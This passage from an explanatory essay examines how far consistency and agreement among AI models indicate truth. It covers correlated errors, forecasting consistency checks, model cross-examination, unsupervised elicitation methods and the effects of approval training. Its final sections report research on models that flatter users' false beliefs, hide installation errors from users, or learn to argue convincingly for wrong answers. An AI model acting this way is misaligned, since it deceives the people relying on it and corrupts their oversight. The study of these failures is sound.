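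Later training can also make a model's answers more uniform. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers per question from two versions of Qwen3 14B. All ten had the same meaning on 1 percent of questions for the version trained only to predict text, and on 28.5 percent for the version trained further for use as an assistant. In another model, the share rose from zero to 1.5 percent after training on example answers, and to 4 percent after training on people's preferences between answers. A third model ended at only 0.5 percent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how developers do the training. These figures include questions where the model repeated a correct answer, which is not a problem.

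*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) may help explain why larger models still make self-consistent errors. In assistant models of up to 72 billion parameters, 16 to 47 percent of false answers occurred even though the model gave substantial probability to the right one, and this share rose with model size. The paper attributes the rise to training that makes larger models commit more firmly to one answer.

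Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this also makes their mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off, so that nothing else changed. He drew eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong ones match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

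If nₐ of n wrong answers give the particular answer a, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match is the sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) over all a, divided by n(n − 1). For example, eight wrong answers that split 5, 2 and 1 give (20 + 2 + 0)/56, or 0.39. Switching reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

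Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which most of a model's answers were wrong fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. A reader is still better off with reasoning switched on, but asking again is less likely to expose the mistakes that remain.

### A second model as a witness

Repeated answers from one model are separate random draws, but they all depend on what the model learned. If it learned a myth, each draw is likely to repeat it, so the draws aren't conditionally independent given the fact. A different model might have learned something else.

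Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This suggests that a second model provides a fairly independent check.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that different models often make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

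The figures of 9.6 and 60 percent are compatible because they have different denominators. Tan and colleagues started with questions that one model got wrong, whether or not the second model got them right. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose there are 100 questions that model A gets wrong, and it gives the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated. Model B gets 75 of them right. On the other 25, it gives A's wrong answer to 15, and for 10 of those 15 it would do so every time. Kim and Garg's measure gives 15/25, or 60 percent, and Tan's gives 10/100, or 10 percent.

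A reader who has asked each model once needs a third figure, which is how often B matches A when A is wrong. In this example, it is 15 percent. If B also matches A on 90 percent of the questions that A gets right, agreement between the two has a likelihood ratio of 6. A second model's agreement can be useful even when its errors overlap heavily with the first's, provided that it usually gets right what the first gets wrong.

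In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They counted cases in which at least one of two models was wrong, then corrected for chance using how often other models gave matching wrong answers to the same question. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the most overlap possible. Pairs of models that wrote most alike averaged 0.17, and those that wrote least alike averaged 0.09. The scores are low partly because the correction removes the effect of wrong answers that nearly every model tends to give, and those are the answers that should worry a reader who relies on two models agreeing.

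*HalluScore* (2026) measures how often models fail on the same questions, whether or not their answers match. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was below 35 percent, while two Qwen models reached nearly 70 percent. GPT-5's overlap may be low largely because it failed so few questions.

| Source | Questions counted | What counts as overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | First model always gives the same wrong answer | Second model always gives that answer too | 9.6% |
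| Kim, Garg and colleagues | Both models wrong | Same wrong option | 60%, or 33% by chance |
| Tieman and Markou | At least one model wrong | Both give the same wrong answer | 0.09 to 0.17 above chance |
| *HalluScore* | Questions that models fail | Both fail, with any answer | Often below 35% for GPT-5 |

### Results from 2026 models

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 75 percent, so a non-expert who had to pick a model at random would have gained from it. Gemini alone was right on 90.5 percent, and the paper's conclusion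 that voting doesn't help is true for someone who already knows which model is best. Some of the shared errors came from the test itself, since a few questions referred to documents that the models couldn't see.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes when they check facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to judge statements about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Both were wrong about the same statement 1.3 to 3.3 times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated. Both models accepted 17 percent of the false basketball scores. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, and found that the errors of judges from different leading companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. A correlation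 of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

Even so, a different model is usually a better second opinion than the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from one model correlated at 0.91, and errors in answers from two different models at 0.59. If every pair of answers has a correlation of r, averaging n of them is worth as much as averaging this many independent answers:

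n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Two answers from the same model are then worth about 1.05 independent answers, and thirty are worth only 1.1. Two answers from different models are worth about 1.26.

Agreement among several models can be much stronger evidence on some subjects than on others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used four models from different families, which were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one chemistry question, all four correctly calculated the energy per mole, but the official answer was per gram. They had made the same assumption about the required unit, and a fifth model might well have made it too.

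Most of these studies used multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where even unrelated mistakes often match. Invented details such as the Hamburg test can vary far more, but models sometimes invent the same ones. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in which models referred to software components that didn't exist. More than one model invented the same component in 55 percent of the cases involving modules, which are named units of code, and in 25 percent of the others. Module names follow conventions, so two models can arrive at the same plausible name for a module that doesn't exist.

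The phone owner should ask a second chatbot about overnight charging without mentioning Hamburg, because a model that sees the first answer may just repeat it. Ordinary writing about batteries gives a model no reason to mention Hamburg, so the second answer would probably leave out the Hamburg test. The myth about draining a new battery is harder to catch this way, because both chatbots may have learned it from the same pages.

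## Checking a model's answers to related questions

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may still contradict it when asked a related question. A chatbot that advises people to drain a new phone completely before the first charge might say in another conversation that running a lithium-ion battery down to zero wears it out. Both claims could be true, but the tension between them gives the phone's owner a reason to look further. The owner can notice this without outside facts about batteries, as long as they have some idea of how the two claims are linked.

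### Forecasts that don't add up

Links between claims are easiest to state when the claims are probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a party will win an election and 0.6 that it won't. Someone who trusts both forecasts should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the party wins, and 60 cents for another that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1, so they don't create this loss and they pass the check, even if the party has almost no chance of winning.

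Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using rules like this on systems whose answers people can't verify. The person checking finds a set of questions whose true answers must fit together in some way, such as adding up to 1. If the model's answers don't fit together that way, at least one of them is wrong.

One such test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Few people could say whether its evaluation of a position is right, but a beginner can see that rotating a board with no pawns and no castling left doesn't change how good the position is for either player. The program scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.5 in only 0.09 percent of cases. In each of those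 cases, at least one of the scores was badly wrong, and a novice could have caught the error by comparing them.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. The table shows how often the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
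| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes's theorem | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 miss by exactly 0.2, so they would narrowly have avoided being counted. Fluri and colleagues also asked the same question four times without rewording it, and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the large violations on reworded questions, with the wording explaining the rest.

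They then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but large inconsistencies between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. The new prompt improved GPT-4's results on one check without making its answers more consistent in general.

Newer models' answers contradict each other less. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI kept to a single position on 71 to 94 percent of questions when researchers resampled their answers.

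### How far consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether more consistent models forecast better. They ran ten checks on models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. The questions were about events that came after the models' training data ended but had been settled by the time of the study.

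They measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee in a market whose prices respond to bets. This measure penalizes violations more heavily when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. For example, forecasts for an event and its negation should sum to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 are off by 0.1, as are forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair guarantees the bettor more than five times as much profit.

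The accuracy measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a correlation near 1 in the table below means forecasters with larger violations were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
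| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same forecast after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but on one set, better results on the negation check went with lower accuracy. This may be because some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation and rewording checks. It fails the conditional check because its answers imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both events happen, but it would answer 0.5 to that question too.

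These correlations help someone choose between forecasters but are little evidence of whether a given forecast is right. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited set of models, left out those that did worse than guessing, and noted that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores on the same two sets of questions at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten checks combined.

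A bad forecaster can also pass every check. For example, it could pick one possible future and give a probability of 1 to everything that happens in it and 0 to everything else. Its forecasts would be perfectly consistent whichever future it picked, which is the alternative-systems objection applied to probabilities.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. They replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts on linked questions with the consistent set that a bettor would have used to profit from the inconsistencies. The new forecasts did better on the checks they had been corrected for, but they were not reliably better on other checks or reliably more accurate.

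*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) argues that reducing a model's incoherence provably improves it. A guaranteed improvement can still be small. In the election example, changing both forecasts from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers their total squared error only from 0.52 to 0.50, whoever wins. The improvement also applies only to the two forecasts together. If the party wins, the change has made the forecast that it would win less accurate.

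### How coherent models' probabilities are

Those experiments used the probabilities that models write down. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) instead trained a classifier to estimate, from a model's internal states, the probability that a statement is true, false or neither (for example, because it is about an invented city). They counted the statement as one of the model's beliefs if "true" was the most likely of the three.

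They applied the classifier to single statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India," and to conditionals of the form "Given x, P." In the logic they used, a conditional is neither true nor false when x is false, so its probability of being true can't exceed that of P alone. Three similar rules connect the remaining probabilities.

Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. At most 0.21 percent of the pairs satisfied all four rules exactly, but small corrections were usually enough to make the rest satisfy them. For a typical model, the median correction was 1.5 percentage points per probability for statements about city locations, 5.2 for the medical uses of drugs and 6.2 for word definitions. Some of this incoherence may come from the classifier rather than the models.

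They also measured how stable each belief was by counting how often it kept enough support given each of the other statements that the model didn't reject, taken one at a time. Average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for definitions. They then paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability, and had a simulated user dispute both. The model's support for the less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although only 11 of those differences were clearly larger than chance.

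Stability could help a reader predict which answers a chatbot will change under pressure, but it is a poor guide to which answers are true. Dies and colleagues point out that a wrong judgment that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable. If a model learned the advice about draining new batteries along with many other outdated claims about them, those claims would support the advice.

### One model questioning another

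People without a ready-made rule can look for contradictions by asking questions, as a lawyer does with a witness. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) automated this. One model makes a claim, and a second model, the examiner, writes questions about it for the first to answer. The examiner then writes follow-up questions for up to five rounds before classifying the claim as correct or incorrect. The procedure needs no person, unlike a debate before a human judge.

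In one example, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked directly who the god of marriage was, the same model answered Hymenaeus, and it described Hera as the goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. The examiner rejected the claim. Examiners asked six or seven questions on average. Many of the questions were rewordings of the claim, and others were about something that would have to be true if the claim were.

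In the main test, ChatGPT examined its own claims on four sets of factual questions. It examined each claim three times, and the majority verdict was final.

| Question set | ChatGPT's claims that were right | False claims caught by asking "Are you sure?" | False claims caught by cross-examination | Rejected claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 81% | 25% | 76% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | 77% | 18% | 81% | 85% |
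| Natural Questions | 53% | 29% | 76% | 82% |
| PopQA | 46% | 36% | 84% | 87% |

These figures imply that the examiner also rejected between about 3 and 15 percent of the true claims. Surviving cross-examination therefore had a likelihood ratio of roughly 3.6 to 5.3. That is much higher than the 1.2 to 1.9 calculated from Ding's figures for repeated answers, but Ding's questions were far harder and the models were different.

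The examiner may have recognized some false claims without relying on contradictions in the answers, because it had the same knowledge as the model it questioned. But Cohen and colleagues found that the follow-up questions helped, at least for GPT-3, which caught fewer of its own false claims without them.

Cross-examination worked best on claims that the model had made up on request. Cohen and colleagues told ChatGPT to give false answers, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica, and the examiner rejected 87 to 99 percent of them. Such claims conflict with more of what the model would write about the subject than ordinary mistakes do.

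In a sample of cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the researchers found that the model had also given false answers to the questions about 80 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model may have learned a set of false statements that agree with each other. In one case, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When questioned, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. Both details are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six corners, with four edges at each.

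A mathematician could still have exposed the mistake with one more question, but doing so required knowing that the corners plus the faces minus the edges must equal 2 in any solid of this kind. An octahedron has eight faces, as its name suggests. Eight corners with three edges at each would make 12 edges, since every edge joins two corners. The total would then be 8 + 8 − 12, which is 4.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) later looked for links between answers to different problems. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and "incorrect but convincing" ones to hard problems in applied mathematics. The judge was a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the mathematics. When it scored solutions one at a time, by how probable it found the text, the deceptive ones scored higher.

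The researchers then grouped the solutions into sets of about five on closely related problems. They scored each set using Shogenji's measure of coherence on a logarithmic scale, which compares how probable the judge found the whole set with how probable it would be if the solutions were independent. This time the honest solutions scored higher, so a judge that had been fooled by single deceptive answers could detect the deception by comparing several.

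Qiu and colleagues go further and argue that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. The experiment doesn't show that, because the instruction was to make the errors convincing, not consistent across problems. A writer working from one false theory could make errors that are both. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not detect mistakes that arise naturally or deception that a model has learned through training.

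Related questions are a good way for the phone owner to check whether the Hamburg study exists. The owner could ask in separate conversations who ran it, how the researchers measured capacity and how much capacity the phones lost. A model that invented the study would have to invent these details too, and they would probably vary between conversations.

### Searching for truth without any answers

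Some researchers have tried to use coherence to find truth directly, without giving the computer any correct answers. Collin Burns and others proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022. They turn each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and record the model's internal state for each. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to give each statement a probability of being true. Training reduces this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

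loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ is the probability for the "yes" statement and p₂ the probability for the "no" statement. The first term is the negation check from the election example and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is zero only when at least one probability is zero, which prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05.

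If we swap the two numbers in every pair, everything the probe had rated likely true becomes likely false. The pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.2 and 0.9, but the sum and the smaller number stay the same, so the loss is still 0.05. A probe that is right about everything therefore gets the same score as one that is wrong about everything. Huntsman's method has the same weakness.

One known answer could settle which label means true, but the probe may not be detecting truth at all. It can meet the requirement perfectly by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether a character mentioned in it agrees with the "yes" answer. If the probe gives 1 and 0 when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it isn't, each pair adds up to 1 and contains a zero, so the loss is zero.

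Sebastian Farquhar and others showed in 2023 that CCS can easily pick up features other than correctness, such as a character's stated preference or irrelevant words added to the text, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). CCS can rule out only labels that break the negation rule, so any set of false labels that follows the rule will pass.

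### Internal coherence maximization

The strongest evidence that coherence can lead to truth comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives a true or false label to each of many claims and looks for the set of labels that fits together best. It uses a model trained only to predict text. The score for a set of labels is:

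score = α × Σ log P(label | its claim and all the other labeled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea. The constant α sets the weight of this sum relative to contradictions between labels. Simple rules, such as that two different answers to a question can't both be true, define what counts as a contradiction.

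Finding the best set of labels exactly would take too long, so the program searches step by step. It starts by labeling about eight claims at random. It then picks another claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and usually rejects those that lower it, doing so more often as the search goes on. It can also revise earlier labels.

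Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a test of computer code is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the test.

Consistency requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of them favor good conduct in one pair and bad conduct in the other, so the labels are hard to predict from each other. The other two are opposites, with claims 2 and 4 true in the first and claims 1 and 3 true in the second. Unlike CCS, the method can use what the model has learned from ordinary text about how people use the word "harmless," so the model assigns the first set a much higher probability.

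The table compares the methods' accuracy. Wen and colleagues used the answer key to choose the better of CCS's two directions, so the comparison favors CCS.

| Task | CCS | Internal coherence maximization | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school math problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
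| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The supplied labels came from individual human raters for the third task and from answer keys for the others. People got the blog question right about 60 percent of the time, so here the method drew out an ability that the raters lacked. The TruthfulQA result is especially relevant because its questions are about common misconceptions, and a method that converged on popular opinion would have done badly.

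The search starts from random labels, but accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately even when all of them were wrong, because the search could correct them later. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. Another reward model produced those scores, so they are weaker evidence about truth than the figures in the table.

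Wen and colleagues designed one task to make the method fail. The task was to pick the better of two poems, where "better" meant that the poem mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's training connects the quality of a poem with the sun. They conclude that the method can draw out only concepts already prominent in the model. They also couldn't rule out that the Llama models had seen the public test questions during training.

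The method's success fits C. I. Lewis's account of coherence better than BonJour's. The model's training text gives its judgments some initial credibility, and the search amplifies that credibility. Qiu and colleagues make the same point. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint probability according to a model that has already learned from text, and argue that this learning supplies the guidance the method seems to lack.

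Their definition can favor a set of answers even when none of them is the most popular answer to its own question. In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one of them. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 35 percent each, but only 17.5 percent of people choose that pair. The most coherent pair is therefore mayonnaise on both. In the same way, a search for coherence can replace a model's first answer to a single question with a better or worse one.

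Qiu and colleagues also consider the objection that such a search might settle on a conspiracy theory. They answer that most coherent falsehoods contradict what the model learned in training, and so receive low scores. That is a good reply for falsehoods that the training text mostly rejects, but it doesn't help with a mistake that the text mostly repeats, like the old advice about new batteries.

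### Tests from 2026

Qiu and colleagues tried a related search on school math problems with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 40 rounds of revising its answers in light of one another, the model's accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent on those problems, and from roughly 30 to 40 percent on problems outside the search. But the search was unstable in early trials, and the researchers suspect that it sometimes drifted toward answers that were highly coherent but less accurate. They made it steadier by drawing half of the new answers from the original model.

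Canavan and colleagues looked for conditions under which such methods fail. They tested CCS and a substitute for internal coherence maximization that needs less computation. In the substitute, a model labels examples, relabels them using those labels as a guide, and repeats. Earlier work had found the substitute about as accurate as the original method, but results from the substitute may not fully apply to the original.

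For each math problem, the researchers showed the model one right and one wrong solution. They then picked one of the two at random and added that a character agreed with it. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think the character's opinion had a larger effect because it is more prominent to the model.

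The researchers also used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When they asked which statements were factually correct, almost every method produced coherent labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On a mixture of math solutions and statements of political values, the methods' confidence was about as high for the value statements, which have no correct answer, as for the math.

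Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. They needed the correct labels to discover that the methods had sorted statements by politics. People would most want to use these methods on questions where nobody has such labels, and answers sorted by political leaning would look just as orderly there as answers sorted by truth.

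## How selection for approval weakens coherence as evidence

A consistency check is more informative when the source hasn't been trained to pass it. A simple model shows how approval training changes how strongly coherence indicates truth when raters reward coherence. The model uses a standard formula with invented numbers.

### How training reweights answers

In approval training without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-scoring answer. With the penalty, the best possible result of training is

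new share = starting share × exp(reward / β) / Z

The starting share is the probability that the model gives a certain answer before training, and the new share is its probability afterward. The reward is the answer's score. β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. Z is the number that makes the new shares add up to 1.

Korbak and colleagues show that this is a form of Bayes's theorem, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward / β) as the evidence. Approval therefore changes the odds of an answer as a likelihood ratio would, even if approval is poor evidence of truth. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory in the 2000s. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that it also holds when the reward comes from checking answers for correctness.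 Any harm from approval training must therefore come from what the reward measures.

### An example with easy and hard questions

Suppose half the questions are easy for the model and half are hard, and judges approve every coherent answer and no others. Approved answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. If β is about 0.455, exp(1/β) is 9, so training multiplies the share of each coherent answer by 9, leaves the other shares unchanged, and then divides every share by Z so that they sum to 1.

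| Answer | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and coherent | 80% | 92.3% | 5% | 15% |
| True and incoherent | 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 1.7% |
| False and coherent | 5% | 5.8% | 20% | 60% |
| False and incoherent | 10% | 1.3% | 70% | 23.3% |

On hard questions, for example, the coherent shares of 0.05 and 0.20 become 0.45 and 1.80. Adding the unchanged 0.05 and 0.70 gives a Z of 3, so the coherent falsehoods' share is 1.80/3, or 60 percent. On easy questions, Z is 7.8.

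| All questions together | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that judges approve | 55% | 87% |
| Answers that are true | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| Approved answers that are true | 77% | 62% |
| False-positive rate | 24% | 73% |
| Likelihood ratio of coherence | 3.8 | 1.3 |

The model has become more accurate, and its developers would see approval rise by 32 points. But a non-expert who relies on coherence now accepts almost three quarters of the wrong answers.

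After training, 94 percent of coherent answers to easy questions are true, and 20 percent of those to hard questions are. These rates are the same as before training because the factor of 9 applies equally to true and false answers. But the share of coherent answers that came from easy questions fell from 77 percent to 57 percent, because the model now produces coherent answers to most hard questions too. Coherence is therefore a weaker sign that the model is reliable on the subject.

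A reader who could tell easy questions from hard ones would avoid this mixing, but coherence would still tell them less than before. A coherent answer to a hard question has a 20 percent chance of being true throughout. The chance that any answer to a hard question is true rises from 10 to 17 percent, so finding that an answer is coherent improves its chances by less. For one kind of question, the likelihood ratio of coherence is

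(TC / FC) × (w × FC + FI) / (w × TC + TI)

where TC, TI, FC and FI are the four starting shares in the order of the table and w is the factor, here 9. For hard questions the ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.25. If it starts above 1, a larger w always brings it closer to 1 but never below.

Incoherence remains a good reason to doubt an answer after selection for approval. Selection reduces the share of incoherent answers from 45 to 13 percent, but 91 percent of incoherent answers are then false, compared with 89 percent before.

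### When approval makes answers less accurate

Accuracy rose in the example because true answers were coherent more often than false ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for when training makes a property of answers more common. They were interested in sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the rule works for any property. If an answer either has the property or doesn't, its share changes by

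p × (1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share of answers with the property, w₁ is their average weight exp(reward / β), and w₀ is the average weight of the rest. The property becomes more common if w₁ is greater than w₀.

On hard questions, selection for approval gives false answers an average weight of 2.8 and true answers 5, so the share of answers that are false falls by about 7 percentage points. But coherent false answers have a weight of 9, while all other answers average 1.5, so the share of answers that are coherent but false triples from 20% to 60%.

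Accuracy would fall if true answers to hard questions were usually less coherent than false ones. Suppose 2 percent of answers to hard questions are true and coherent, 8 percent are true and incoherent, and 40 percent are false and coherent. Training with the same factor would then cut accuracy on hard questions from 10 to 6 percent. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) formally models this possibility, in which the truthful answer may be less fluent or admit uncertainty and the reward model may score a polished false answer higher. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters often prefer fluent or confident answers even when those answers are wrong.

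Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then sampled several ordinary replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

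A sycophantic reply coheres with what the user already believes, which is different from having sentences that support each other, but selection works the same way on both kinds of coherence. The factor p × (1 − p) also implies that training has little effect where a model almost always answers correctly, since p is then close to 0. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and training that reaches the exact optimum, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training meets neither condition.

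### Different judges and different models

Some judges know some of the facts. Suppose they always reject a certain fraction of the coherent falsehoods, so that training doesn't multiply those answers by 9. The table shows how strong coherence then is as evidence for a later reader without that knowledge, and includes two other changes to the example.

| Case | Accuracy | Wrong answers that are coherent | Likelihood ratio of coherence |
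|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 24% | 3.8 |
| Judges catch no coherent falsehoods | 54.8% | 73% | 1.3 |
| Judges catch half of them | 59.1% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Judges catch nine in ten | 64.7% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Judges catch all of them | 66.8% | 23% | 4.3 |
| Judges approve nothing on hard questions | 51.5% | 27% | 3.6 |
| Model learns to make more falsehoods coherent | 50.8% | 93% | 1.1 |

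Accuracy improves steadily as judges get better, but judges have to be very good for coherence to keep its value as evidence of truth. Even if they catch nine in ten coherent falsehoods, training makes the ones they miss nine times as common.

Judges who know the limits of their knowledge can preserve most of coherence's value as evidence without catching any errors. If they approve coherent answers only when the questions are easy, the ratio falls only from 3.8 to 3.6, because training no longer favors coherent answers to hard questions. But accuracy then rises by 4 points instead of 7.

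Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze judges who see only part of what happened. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who sees no errors may assume that the installation worked, and an assistant trained on such users' ratings learns to hide failures. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of training maximizes how good the results look given the judge's beliefs. If the resulting behavior isn't the best available, it must lead the judge to overestimate the results more than the best behavior would, or give up real performance to look better, or both.

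Lang and colleagues measure overstatement by how much the judge's estimate exceeds the true value. In the worked example, a true answer counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A judge who learned before training that 77 percent of coherent answers were true, and never revises that figure, overrates each coherent falsehood by 0.77. Training raises coherent falsehoods from 12.5 to 33 percent of all answers. They note that the problem would disappear if the judge reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaved, which they consider unrealistic.

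The last row of the table drops the assumption that training only makes existing answers more or less common. Real training changes a model's parameters and may teach it to write answers it would hardly ever have written before. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports that a trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently than it had before training. If the model in the table learned to make half of its incoherent false answers to hard questions coherent, only 8 percent of its coherent answers to those questions would be true, instead of 20 percent, and coherence would be almost no evidence of truth.

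Training on coherence looks much better if telling the truth is the easiest way to be coherent. This could happen if judges compared answers to many related questions, since a false answer would then need many other false answers to support it. Suppose coherent falsehoods begin as only 1 percent of answers to each kind of question, with incoherent falsehoods making up the difference. Training cuts coherence's likelihood ratio from 47 to 9, but accuracy rises to 65 percent, and 95 percent of coherent answers are true. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should do more to train models for self-consistency and treat the relations between a model's answers as the main thing to improve.

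### Goodhart's law

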